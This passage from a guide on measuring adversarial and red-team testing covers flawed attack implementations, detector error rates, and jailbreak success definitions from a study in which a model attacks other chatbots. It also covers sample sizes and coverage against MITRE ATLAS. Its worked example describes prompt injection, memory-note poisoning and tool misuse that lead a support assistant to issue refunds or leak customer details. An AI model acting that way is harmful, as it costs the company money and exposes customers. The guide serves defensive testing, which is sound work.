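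Croce and Hein (2021) designed that version in *Mind the Box* after showing that existing PGD attacks for this measure were weak because they didn't properly account for the limits on pixel values. For example, an attack might use its whole budget of 1 to brighten a single pixel from 0.8. The pixel can rise only to 1, so the attack wastes four-fifths of its budget. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how robust models were to attacks under this measure.

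On CIFAR-10, the original code for the new attack had an average optimality of 90.9%, while ART's version scored about 26%. Against each network, the results were:

| Network | Optimality, original code | Optimality, ART | Success rate, ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 12% | 100% |
| Certified defence, which guarantees the answer against small changes | 83% | 33% | 100% |
| Training on attacked images, to resist unseen attacks | 89% | 42% | 100% |
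| Gradient obfuscation, which makes gradients hard to use | 91% | 37% | 100% |
| Training on attacked images, with data augmentation | 97% | 3% | 94% |

ART's version nearly always found a change that worked, with success rates averaging 98.8%, but the change was usually much larger than necessary. The success rates don't reflect this because they count successful changes of any size. A team that used ART's version to measure the smallest successful change would have thought all five networks far more robust than they were.

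Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and traced the drop to one setting. ART's version started from five random points, while the original started from one. The extra starts used more passes at each budget, so the attack stopped before it had tried the smaller budgets.

More starts are normally an advantage. secml-torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial from a newer library, shows how to run PGD from several random points and keep the strongest result for each image. The combined result can't be worse than any single run. The payment company would therefore probably lose nothing from ART's five starts if it tested at one fixed budget with no limit on passes. The five starts did harm in AttackBench because the attack also had to search for the smallest change within a limited number of passes.

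It is unclear whether the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has since changed this default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) repeats the result without mentioning a fix and advises users to audit an attack's implementation before relying on the attack. The default also affects teams that never choose APGD by name, because ART's AutoAttack includes two versions of APGD. A team can check its own copy by printing the attack's settings before a run.

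The APGD attack in torchattacks, another library in AttackBench, takes ten steps from one starting point by default. A tester who switches from ART to torchattacks and keeps the defaults is therefore running a different test, even though the attack has the same name.

An attack's original code isn't always the best version. On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% when measured by straight-line distance and 97% when measured by the largest change to any pixel. The original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two versions used different loss functions.

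The original used cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the loss is 0 and its gradient can vanish, leaving the attack no direction to move in. AdvLib's loss compares the network's raw scores for different classes, which still differ when p rounds to 1. This may explain part of the gap.

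Other attacks crashed. The torchattacks version of DeepFool hit an indexing error on some batches, and a Foolbox attack failed while projecting an image back to within its budget. Crashes are easy to notice, but the failure of APGD in torchattacks was harder to spot. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on batches of CIFAR-10 images, it made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate against the undefended network was 5.2%, presumably from images that the network already misclassified. When they gave it one image at a time, it made about 800 forward passes and was among the best attacks they tested.

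With straight-line distance as the measure, the idle runs have published optimality scores of 56% to 71%, although the formula should give an attack that does nothing a score of 0. Cinà and colleagues don't explain this, so it is safer to ignore the optimality score of any implementation with a low success rate. The finding about ART's APGD isn't affected, because that attack nearly always succeeded.

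DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, tested 16 attacks against 13 defended models. In 2019 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini published a critique of it, which Cinà and colleagues cite as evidence of flaws in DEEPSEC's code. They add that DEEPSEC tested attacks at a single, arbitrary budget, which would not show whether an attack that failed at that budget would succeed at a larger one.

AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, with most settings at their defaults. Its rankings are little help in choosing an attack on payment records, but the payment company can look for the same kinds of failure.

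### Checks on an attack that finds nothing

A team that gets a success rate near zero should rule out a broken attack before it credits the model. Several checks take only a few minutes:

- **Count the calls.** An attack that should make 1,000 steps but calls the model once hasn't run.
- **Plot the attack's loss at each step.** The number that the attack is trying to minimise should fall. (PGD maximises the model's loss, so there the model's loss should rise.) A flat line suggests that the gradient is zero, and a line that jumps up and down suggests that the steps are too large.
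- **Raise the budget.** The success rate should rise with it, or at least not fall. With no limit on the change, an evasion attack should succeed on practically every input, because it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
- **Compare white-box with black-box attacks.** An attacker who can see the gradients has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more. If a black-box attack succeeds more often at the same budget, the white-box attack isn't making good use of the gradients.
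- **Compare many steps with one.** PGD should do at least as well as the one-step gradient-sign attack. If it doesn't, its step size is probably wrong.
- **Attack something weak.** The same code should easily fool an undefended model, or find a weakness that the team already knows about.

For the last check, suppose the team tests the payment company's old formula with a score-based attack but mistakenly uses the connection it built to imitate the thief, which returns only "blocked" or "approved". The answer is "blocked" at both $399 and $401, so the attack estimates a slope of zero, leaves the amount at $400, and reports a success rate of 0%.

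The team knows that an order of $175 from the thief's new account gets through, so an attack allowed to reduce the amount by $225 or more should succeed. The success rate stays at 0% even when the attack is allowed to reduce the amount to $1, which shows that the test is broken. The plot of the loss would be flat, and HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's decisions, would find the limit through the same connection.

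In AttackBench, gradient obfuscation weakened one attack far more than another. When Cinà and colleagues measured changes by straight-line distance, FAB, a minimum-norm attack, had an optimality of 96.8% against the undefended CIFAR-10 network but only 1.4% against the network with gradient obfuscation. APGD still scored 92.8% against the obfuscated network. FAB did fool that network on 93.6% of images, but only with changes far larger than necessary, so a team that relied on FAB would have thought the defence was excellent.

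Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this work. They sorted failures by how they disrupt a gradient-based search, and proposed six indicators that software can calculate during an attack, along with a procedure for applying the matching fix. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three fields. Two of the failures had not been reported before and affected many popular implementations and published evaluations, so a widely used attack needs checking as much as a custom one.

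These checks can't show whether the team chose the right attack, and an attacker may still design a new one around a particular defence.

### Errors in the detector

The ticket team can check refunds in the log, but it has to read the replies to find out whether the assistant has revealed another customer's details. A search for exact matches catches an address copied in full but misses a reply that describes the same house as the one next to the post office on Mill Road. A language model used as a judge would probably catch that reply, but it would also flag some harmless ones.

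Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the team files 1,000 malicious tickets, the assistant reveals customer details in 2% of its replies, and the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
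|---|---|---|---|
| Details revealed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Nothing revealed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The test gives an attack success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Of the 67 flags, 49 (about 73%) are false. The detector classifies about 95% of replies correctly, but harmless replies outnumber leaks by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

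These errors also distort comparisons. If an earlier version of the assistant leaked details in 10% of its replies, the same detector would have flagged 13.5% of that version's replies. The measured rate would then have only halved between versions, even though the true rate fell by four-fifths.

A team that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them. If p is the true success rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the measured rate is

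m = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.017/0.85, which is 2%. When successes are rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate a lot. With the same 67 flags, the rate would be 0.8% if the true specificity were 94%, and 3.1% if it were 96%. The team would have to label a great many harmless replies to tell a specificity of 94% from one of 96%.

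Reading all 67 flagged replies is simpler, takes the team an hour or two, and removes the false positives. Finding the two missed leaks is harder. A random sample of 100 from the 933 unflagged replies has only about a 20% chance of including at least one of them. The team can instead write 50 replies that reveal an invented customer's details in different ways, run the detector on them, and count how many it misses. The result depends on the quality of the examples, which should include partial addresses, paraphrases and other languages.

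The assistant's success rate should count only the attempts that reached it. If a spam filter deletes 30 of 100 tickets and five of the remaining 70 succeed, the success rate is 5% for the application with its filter and 7.1% for the assistant alone. Timeouts and empty replies need similar care, because a detector that looks for forbidden text counts a blank reply as safe.

### Lenient and strict definitions of success

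Even a careful human reader has to decide how much the model must do before an attack counts as successful. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, applied a lenient and a strict definition to the same replies. They had a language model attack six others, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, in conversations of up to 15 turns. It pursued seven harmful goals with each model, such as getting a guide to burgling a house. Each goal came from a different category, and each run consisted of 42 attacks.

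Shen and colleagues used a jury of three models from different companies to judge the replies, because earlier research had found that a single judge tends to favour longer answers and its own writing. One juror filled in a checklist, a second challenged the verdict, and the third defended it. After two rounds of debate, the jury voted on each item.

Three items on the checklist were critical. The reply had to contain complete, structured harmful information, use real values instead of placeholders, and give specific methods or steps that someone could follow. An attack met the lenient definition if the reply passed any of these items, and the strict definition if it passed all three. For example, organised instructions with the quantities left blank could be a lenient success but not a strict one.

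The researchers ran the whole test three times with the same settings:

| Run | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 42 (100%) | 28 of 42 (66.7%) |
| B | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 29 of 42 (69.0%) |
| C | 41 of 42 (97.6%) | 33 of 42 (78.6%) |

Run A had the most successes under the lenient definition and the fewest under the strict one. The lenient definition also hid most of the differences between models. In run C, all seven attacks succeeded under the lenient definition against five of the six models, but under the strict one, successes ranged from four against GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 to seven against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large. With only seven attacks per model, even that difference could be due to chance.

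The strict rate varied by 12 percentage points between runs although nobody had changed anything. With 42 attacks, about that much variation is expected from chance. A standard 95% confidence interval for run A alone is about 52% to 79%, which includes run C's result. A team that ran the test once before a change and once after could easily mistake a difference of this size for an effect of the change.

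The jury also made mistakes in a pilot where Shen and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 34 replies. It missed one of the 20 harmful replies and wrongly flagged five of the 14 harmless ones (about 36%). With so few harmless replies, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The researchers treat the pilot as a sanity check, not proof that the jury is accurate.

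False positives matter most where few attacks succeed. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues stopped the attacking model after the early part of its plan, and lenient success fell to 28.6% (12 of 42). If the jury had flagged 36% of harmless replies, as it did in the pilot, it would have reported about 15 successes even if every attack had failed. Its error rate must have been lower in this experiment, but nobody measured it, so it is hard to say how many of the 12 were real.

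The jury's scores also guided the attacking model during the conversation. An attacker with this feedback may learn to satisfy the jury instead of obtaining something harmful, a risk Shen and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their success rates as an upper bound for a real attacker, who would see only the target's replies. One juror, Gemma 3, was also one of the six targets. A team can reduce these problems by using one detector to guide the attack and another to count successes.

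The ticket team needs to define success in writing before the test. For refunds, a lenient definition could count any attempt by the assistant to call the refund tool, while a strict one could count only payments that appear in the log. For personal details, the lenient definition could count any fact about another customer, and the strict one could require a name with a full address. The lenient count measures how often the attacker influences the model, and the strict count measures how often the company suffers the harm it was testing for. If the team reports only one count, readers need to know which.

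### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the team files 300 malicious tickets and the assistant never issues an improper refund. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is roughly 3/n. For 300 attempts the limit is about 1%, so a test with no successes is compatible with an attack that works about once in every 100 tries.

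An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a rate of 1% succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Few teams would accept those odds after a test with no failures. The table shows how the risk falls as the number of clean attempts grows:

| Attempts by the team, all without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker's chance with 100 attempts at that rate |
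|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

To bring the last figure down to 5%, the team needs about 58 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker can make, or roughly 5,800 against an attacker with 100 attempts. The company can also limit how many tickets a new customer may file. If that leaves an attacker only five attempts, about 290 clean ones are enough.

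These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 different tickets, each filed ten times. If success depends mostly on the wording, repeating a ticket adds little information, so the team has effectively tested only 30 cases. The upper bound on the share of wordings that work is then about 10%, not 1%. Likewise, garak's 840/840 would give an upper bound of about 0.4% if the replies were independent, but they come from only 84 prompts.

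An average of 1% can also describe very different assistants. One might fall for any malicious ticket about once in 100 tries, so an attacker only has to keep trying. Another might always fall for one wording and never for the other 99, so repeating the wrong ticket achieves nothing, but anyone who learns the right wording can get a refund every time. The team can tell them apart by recording results for each ticket instead of only the total. Even then, the figures apply only to an attacker who uses tickets like the ones in the test. Someone who learns from each reply may do much better.

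Repetition makes detector errors worse as well. Some testers count an attack as successful if any of 100 attempts gets flagged. If the detector has a specificity of 95%, a perfectly safe assistant would fail that test more than 99% of the time, because the chance of 100 correct verdicts in a row is 0.6%. For the same reason, an automated search that stops at the first flag will often stop at a false one. The team should have a person read the flagged reply before the search ends, and then file the same ticket again several times to estimate how often the attack works.

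## Measuring how much of a technique catalogue a library covers

A team may trust the results of the attacks it ran and still not know which attacks it left out. It can find out by comparing its tests with a public list of attack techniques and measuring coverage, the share of the list that the tests exercise. MITRE ATLAS is a good list to start with because it also records how much evidence there is for each technique.

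### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS grew out of a threat matrix that MITRE and Microsoft released in autumn 2020 with IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and several other organisations. It takes its format from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Besides defensive measures, which it calls mitigations, ATLAS contains:

- **Tactics**, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as gathering information or keeping a foothold.
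- **Techniques**, which are ways of achieving those goals.
- **Sub-techniques**, which are more specific versions of a technique.
- **Case studies**, which break an attack into steps and link the steps to techniques.

For example, an attacker who plants an instruction in the ticket assistant's customer notes is using a technique called AI Agent Context Poisoning. Its two sub-techniques are Memory, which covers text that an agent keeps between sessions, such as these notes, and Thread, which covers text that lasts for only one conversation.

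Outsiders can propose ATLAS entries. Cunningham and Dotter describe new procedures for submitting techniques, mitigations and case studies, which came out of a project between MITRE and 16 companies. The ATLAS website checks the format of uploaded case studies, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, but this can't show whether an attack happened as described. MITRE also collects reports through an incident-sharing website, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) announced that September. A catalogue built this way probably leans towards attacks that somebody noticed and was willing to report.

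In 2025 MITRE began labelling each technique with its maturity, meaning the level of evidence that attackers can use it or have used it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three labels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

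*What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security company Expel, describes the catalogue as built from documented incidents and red-team findings "rather than theory". That overstates the evidence for the feasible techniques, some of which may never have worked outside a laboratory.

The labels don't measure how difficult a technique is or how much damage it would do. They can also be out of date. A rival can copy a company's model through its public interface without the company noticing, so a technique may stay at "demonstrated" long after someone has used it in a real attack.

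### A growing denominator

ATLAS has more than tripled its number of techniques in five years:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| November 2025 (version 5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes, *October 2021* (2021) and the 2025 updates page. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the November figures but dates the previous release to October instead of September. The August figures come from Expel, which credits them to MITRE. The number of case studies rose from 15 in 2021 to 33 in version 5.0.0 and 42 in version 5.1.0.

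Much of the recent growth concerns agents. MITRE worked with Zenity, a security company, to develop the new agent techniques in version 5.0.0. The release added 15 entries, eight of them sub-techniques, and renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

A team's coverage can therefore fall even though its tests haven't changed. If every technique applied to its system, a team that tested 40 techniques would have covered 61% of version 5.0.0 but only 40% of the August 2026 catalogue. ATLAS now has monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter, so a coverage figure should include the catalogue's version and date.

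### Listing, mapping and counting

The calculation starts with a list of the techniques that apply to the system. Expel recommends first inventorying every model and training pipeline, including features built on another company's model. The payment company has ruled out prompt injection for its fraud classifier, but it should keep the technique on the list for any chatbot in the same inventory.

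Excluding an untested technique as inapplicable raises the coverage figure without any more testing. If a team has tested 40 of 100 techniques, coverage is 40%. If it then decides that 20 of the untested ones don't apply, coverage rises to 50% (40 of 80). Someone who doesn't benefit from a high figure should therefore check the team's reasons for each exclusion.

Next, the team matches each test to the techniques it exercises, and the match is rarely one-to-one. The garak study of reasoning models used 17 variants of the DAN role-play prompt, which together would count as one tick, for jailbreaking. The PyRIT test that files a ticket and looks for a refund could count as two ticks, one for prompt injection and one for making an agent use its tools.

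A useful rule is to count a technique as covered only if the test would detect it succeeding. The refund test may leave an instruction in the customer notes, but the team hasn't tested context poisoning unless someone checks the notes or files a second ticket.

MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as a single file, ATLAS.yaml, so a short script can count its techniques. The project description on Ecosyste.ms includes a few lines of Python that load the file. The file lists techniques and sub-techniques together, so counting every item in version 5.0.0 would give 112 when there are only 66 techniques.

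The team also has to decide whether to count sub-techniques separately. A test that plants an instruction in the notes covers the Memory version of context poisoning but not the Thread version. Its coverage is one out of one if the team counts techniques, but one out of two if it counts sub-techniques.

### Weighting by maturity and harm

The 40% figure looks worse once the team separates the techniques by maturity:

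| Maturity | Techniques that apply | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Demonstrated | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Feasible | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The team has tested half of the techniques known only from research, but just a quarter of those that attackers have used. This could easily happen to a team that picks the tests that are easiest to run with its library.

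If the team adds tests for 15 more techniques, its overall coverage rises to 55% whichever ones it chooses. Coverage of realized techniques rises from 25% to 100% if the team chooses the 15 that are missing, but stays at 25% if it chooses only feasible ones.

A team that wants a single figure can give each technique a weight:

weighted coverage = (sum of the weights of tested techniques) / (sum of the weights of all techniques that apply)

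With weights of 3 for realized, 2 for demonstrated and 1 for feasible, weighted coverage is (15 + 20 + 25)/(60 + 60 + 50), or 60/170, which is about 35%. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, it is 105/340, or about 31%. Both sets of weights are arbitrary, so the table is more informative than either percentage.

The same formula works for harm. For the ticket assistant, the team might score five of the techniques in ATLAS like this:

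| Technique | What it could mean for the assistant | Harm score | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | An attacker learns which tools it has | 1 | Yes |
| LLM Prompt Injection | It follows a stranger's instruction, with no further effect | 1 | Yes |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | It issues an improper $50 refund | 4 | Yes |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | It saves an instruction in the notes and acts on it later | 4 | No |
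| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | It emails another customer's details to a stranger | 10 | No |

The team has tested three of the five techniques, or 60%, but its coverage weighted by harm is only 6/20, or 30%. The harm scores apply only to this assistant. For example, if the company raised the refund limit to $5,000, the score for tool invocation would have to rise.

Ranking techniques by maturity and by harm can give different priorities. A technique that has worked only in a laboratory may still deserve a test if it could expose every customer's address. The team should probably start with techniques that are both realized and harmful, then use its judgment about the rest.

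### What Arsenal's ten abilities cover

Arsenal, the plug-in that imitates a break-in and can end by attacking a model, shows how a mapping can make a tool look broader than it is. MITRE ATLAS documents ten abilities, each of which is an action that the tool can carry out, and files them under five tactics:

| Tactic | Abilities | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 4 | Scan for addresses in use, and list a machine's network interfaces, its addresses and the ports where it accepts connections |
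| Collection | 3 | Find TensorFlow model files, gather them for copying, and run an image classifier on any images found |
| Discovery | 1 | Find a TorchServe server and the models it hosts |
| ML model access | 1 | Reach the address that returns a model's predictions |
| ML attack staging | 1 | Build a Counterfit target and attack it |

The small plug-in's ten abilities cover five of the 16 tactics in the current catalogue, or 31%, but only the last ability attacks a model. One of the others uses an image classifier, but only to sort through images.

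The other nine are still worth running, but they don't show whether the fraud classifier is easy to fool. None of the ten would add anything to the ticket team's tests of prompt injection or tool misuse.

Counting abilities can also understate a tool's coverage. The last ability can use Counterfit to run HopSkipJump, which evades a model, or CopycatCNN, which copies one. It could count as covering at least two techniques, although a run with only one of those attacks should count as covering only one.

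Some of the placements are debatable as well. ATT&CK puts listing a compromised machine's network addresses under discovery, and keeps reconnaissance for what an attacker learns before the break-in. Someone who followed ATT&CK could move all four of Arsenal's reconnaissance abilities to discovery, which would reduce its coverage from five tactics to four without any change to the tool.

### One tick for many kinds of attack

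Teams often show coverage as a coloured chart, with a green box for every technique they have marked as covered. MITRE's ATLAS Navigator is a web application for annotating the ATLAS matrix in this way. A green box can overstate coverage, because a technique can be a broad category and a single test may exercise only one of many ways to carry it out.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has been working on this problem for ordinary computer networks. Its work is about detecting attacks from the records that computers keep, not testing AI models. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes counting a technique's implementations, or behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out.

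Her example is an attacker who creates a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a set time. The attacker can use PowerShell, a Registry edit, the command-line program schtasks.exe, or an XML file. The result may be the same, but each method leaves different traces. If a company's detection rules catch two of a technique's eight known implementations, implementation coverage is 2/8, but an ordinary chart could still show a green box for that technique.

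Feffer adds two measures of quality. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid a detection rule, and precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for a particular filename may be precise, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming the file. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) argues that testing a rule against only one hacking tool can make the rule look better than it is, because the rule may depend on a detail of that tool and miss another tool that does the same thing underneath.

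The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since applied its method to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. According to the Center's *Blog Posts*, the case shows that high coverage of ATT&CK techniques can hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in the detection rules. The Center drew a similar lesson from a study of 144 detection rules for Windows.

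Those findings do not measure AI attack libraries, but the same arithmetic works for the ticket assistant. The ticket team can plant an injected instruction in four places, and the instruction can take effect immediately or wait in the customer notes, which makes eight routes. A team that tries only tickets and attachments, and looks only for immediate effects, has tested two of the eight but can still mark prompt injection as covered.

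Partial credit would show this. In the earlier example, the team tested five of the 20 realized techniques. If each test exercised only a quarter of the technique's known implementations, the team's score would be 1.25 out of 20, or about 6%, instead of 25%.

That figure depends on how finely the team divides the implementations. If it counts Word and PDF attachments separately, the denominator grows and the coverage falls. Feffer and her colleagues built their catalogue by using a language model to break ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of small attack tests into a standard form. Since their catalogue describes ATT&CK techniques, the ticket team would have to draw up its own list for prompt injection. It could limit the list to the few techniques with the highest harm scores, where a false sense of safety would do the most harm.

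Coverage gaps also mean different things in detection and attack testing. A company will miss an attack if its detection rules don't cover that implementation, whereas an attack that nobody has tested might not work. Low implementation coverage therefore means that the ticket team knows little about how vulnerable the assistant is.

Even a tested implementation may deserve little credit if its attack is weak. For instance, ART's version of APGD would get the same tick as the original code, which is much stronger.

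### Counting against OWASP and NIST instead

Coverage can also be measured against OWASP's short lists of the main risks in AI applications, which include one for language models and a newer one for agents. OWASP (2026) describes the newer list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, as covering the most critical risks facing autonomous systems. These lists are meant to set priorities, so they leave out much of the detail in ATLAS, such as the separate steps an attacker takes before reaching the model.

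A high coverage figure is much easier to reach with a list of ten risks than with a longer catalogue. A team that runs one test for each risk can claim 100% coverage. If each test matches a different ATLAS technique and 100 techniques apply, the same ten tests cover 10% of them. Both figures are correct, but a customer who sees only the first is likely to overestimate how much the team tested.

NIST's taxonomy can be coarser still, because at its broadest level the 2025 edition has only four groups. ART has attacks in all of them except misuse, which makes it a good illustration of how much the list matters:

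| List | ART's coverage |
|---|---|
| ART's own four families (evasion, poisoning, extraction, inference) | 4 of 4, or 100% |
| NIST's four broad groups | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| All ATLAS techniques in August 2026, if ART's attacks match ten of them | 10 of 101, or about 10% |

The ten in the last row is an assumption for this example, but even if the true number were 20, coverage would be only about 20%. Much of ATLAS describes things that ART was never meant to do, such as stealing passwords from an agent's configuration.

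Measuring coverage against NIST's more detailed entries would give another figure, but those entries are about to change. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of a new edition, with comments due by 18 December. It organises attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them alongside the general one. The agent index might suit the ticket team better than the four broad groups, but the team should wait for the final version before comparing results from year to year.

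ATT&CK is a better denominator for the parts of a test that involve ordinary computers. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the October release. Arsenal's network scans belong on that list as much as on ATLAS, but a test that splits a fraudulent order into three would match little on it.

For the ticket assistant, it is probably best to use the OWASP list to check that the team hasn't forgotten a major risk, and ATLAS to count the tests in detail. The team should choose its lists before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever gives the highest figure. It should be equally careful with vendors' figures. Expel, for example, labels its detection rules with ATLAS techniques, but a label means that a product may notice an attack, not that anyone has tried the attack on the customer's model.

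## Comparing test coverage with recorded attacks

A catalogue lists a technique once, whether attackers use it every day or it has only been used in a laboratory. To find out whether a library tests what attackers do, a team needs a list of the steps attackers took in recorded incidents. Such records are scarce for machine learning, and many concern something other than fooling a model.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

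Many of the attacks in ART, Foolbox and SecML use gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff from Meta and Norton, asked whether anyone outside research does the same. The paper grew out of a seminar in July 2022, where several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

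They then obtained data from a security company with a deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate real login pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

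This is good evidence that simple tricks work against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The 9,000 pages were the ones the detector classified with low confidence. A more successful attack would have been classified as harmless with high confidence, and no expert would have looked at it. The sample was also small, as the website for *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if those were a random sample and gradient attacks were easy to recognise, finding none in 100 would allow for a rate of about 3%, or 270 of the 9,000.

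Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with black-box access and as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last of the leading teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a query count is a poor measure of an attacker's effort because it leaves out time. An attacker with a tight deadline would probably prefer 608 quick queries to 320 slow ones.

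Their last case is Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on repeated queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The spammer gets no immediate verdict and may not know which layer stopped the message or whether a model was involved. HopSkipJump would struggle against this system because it needs a clear yes or no after each query.

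The researchers explain all this by saying that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. They quote a comment that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious sign of a common origin, rather than calculating an adversarial example.

Research papers rarely report how much money or human effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and classed 88 as adversarial machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. Libraries take many of their attacks from papers like these, so they probably have the same gaps.

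Later papers have repeated the claim about gradients without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting intruders on computer networks, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it. The paper does argue that gradient attacks would be difficult in that field, because outsiders can't normally query an intrusion detector or see its gradients, and because many features of network traffic depend on each other. But Apruzzese and colleagues were more cautious than their title. Their poster ends: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

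### What outsiders can reach

An attack can't happen if the attacker lacks the access it needs. A survey in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in their systems (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders enough access for white-box evasion, while 34.6% described one that gave enough for black-box evasion. A quarter described a system that gave outsiders no access.

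They also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed:

| Queries an outsider can make | Share of respondents | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |
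| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the research falls in the range of query limits that companies reported least often, except for limits above 100,000, which only a handful allowed. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the respondents' systems. Reducing that to 100 queries would add fewer than five percentage points, but reducing it well below 100 could add another 15. A team short of time might therefore test with a very small query budget and a very large one, and skip the middle.

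Grosse and colleagues found a similar mismatch for poisoning. Of 16 papers they considered, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access their training data at all. Attackers could still tamper with data or models before a company gets them, since many respondents used some public data and 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further.

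These figures measure access, not vulnerability. Grosse and colleagues sometimes describe the 4.1% as vulnerable, but they didn't attack anyone's model. The true exposure could be higher, because respondents could report only the access routes they knew about, and they might not have known about a model file in badly protected storage. The survey also had few respondents outside Europe and North America.

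Grosse's earlier survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning:

- Three described evasion. One was about job applicants who submitted many applications to learn what worked. The other two involved self-driving cars that misread images, and those respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.
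- Two described poisoning. In one case, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

Of the other 19, six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as criminals mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Some respondents came from an online community for ART, so they may have been more alert to these attacks than most practitioners.

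Elsewhere in the survey, one respondent described users who tried different comments to see what set off the company's abuse filters, then shared what they learned. Together, these users were running a black-box search. If 50 people each try ten comments, they make 500 queries, although no single account does anything unusual. A library that runs every query from one test account won't show whether the company would notice a search spread across many accounts.

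### The ATLAS cases re-examined

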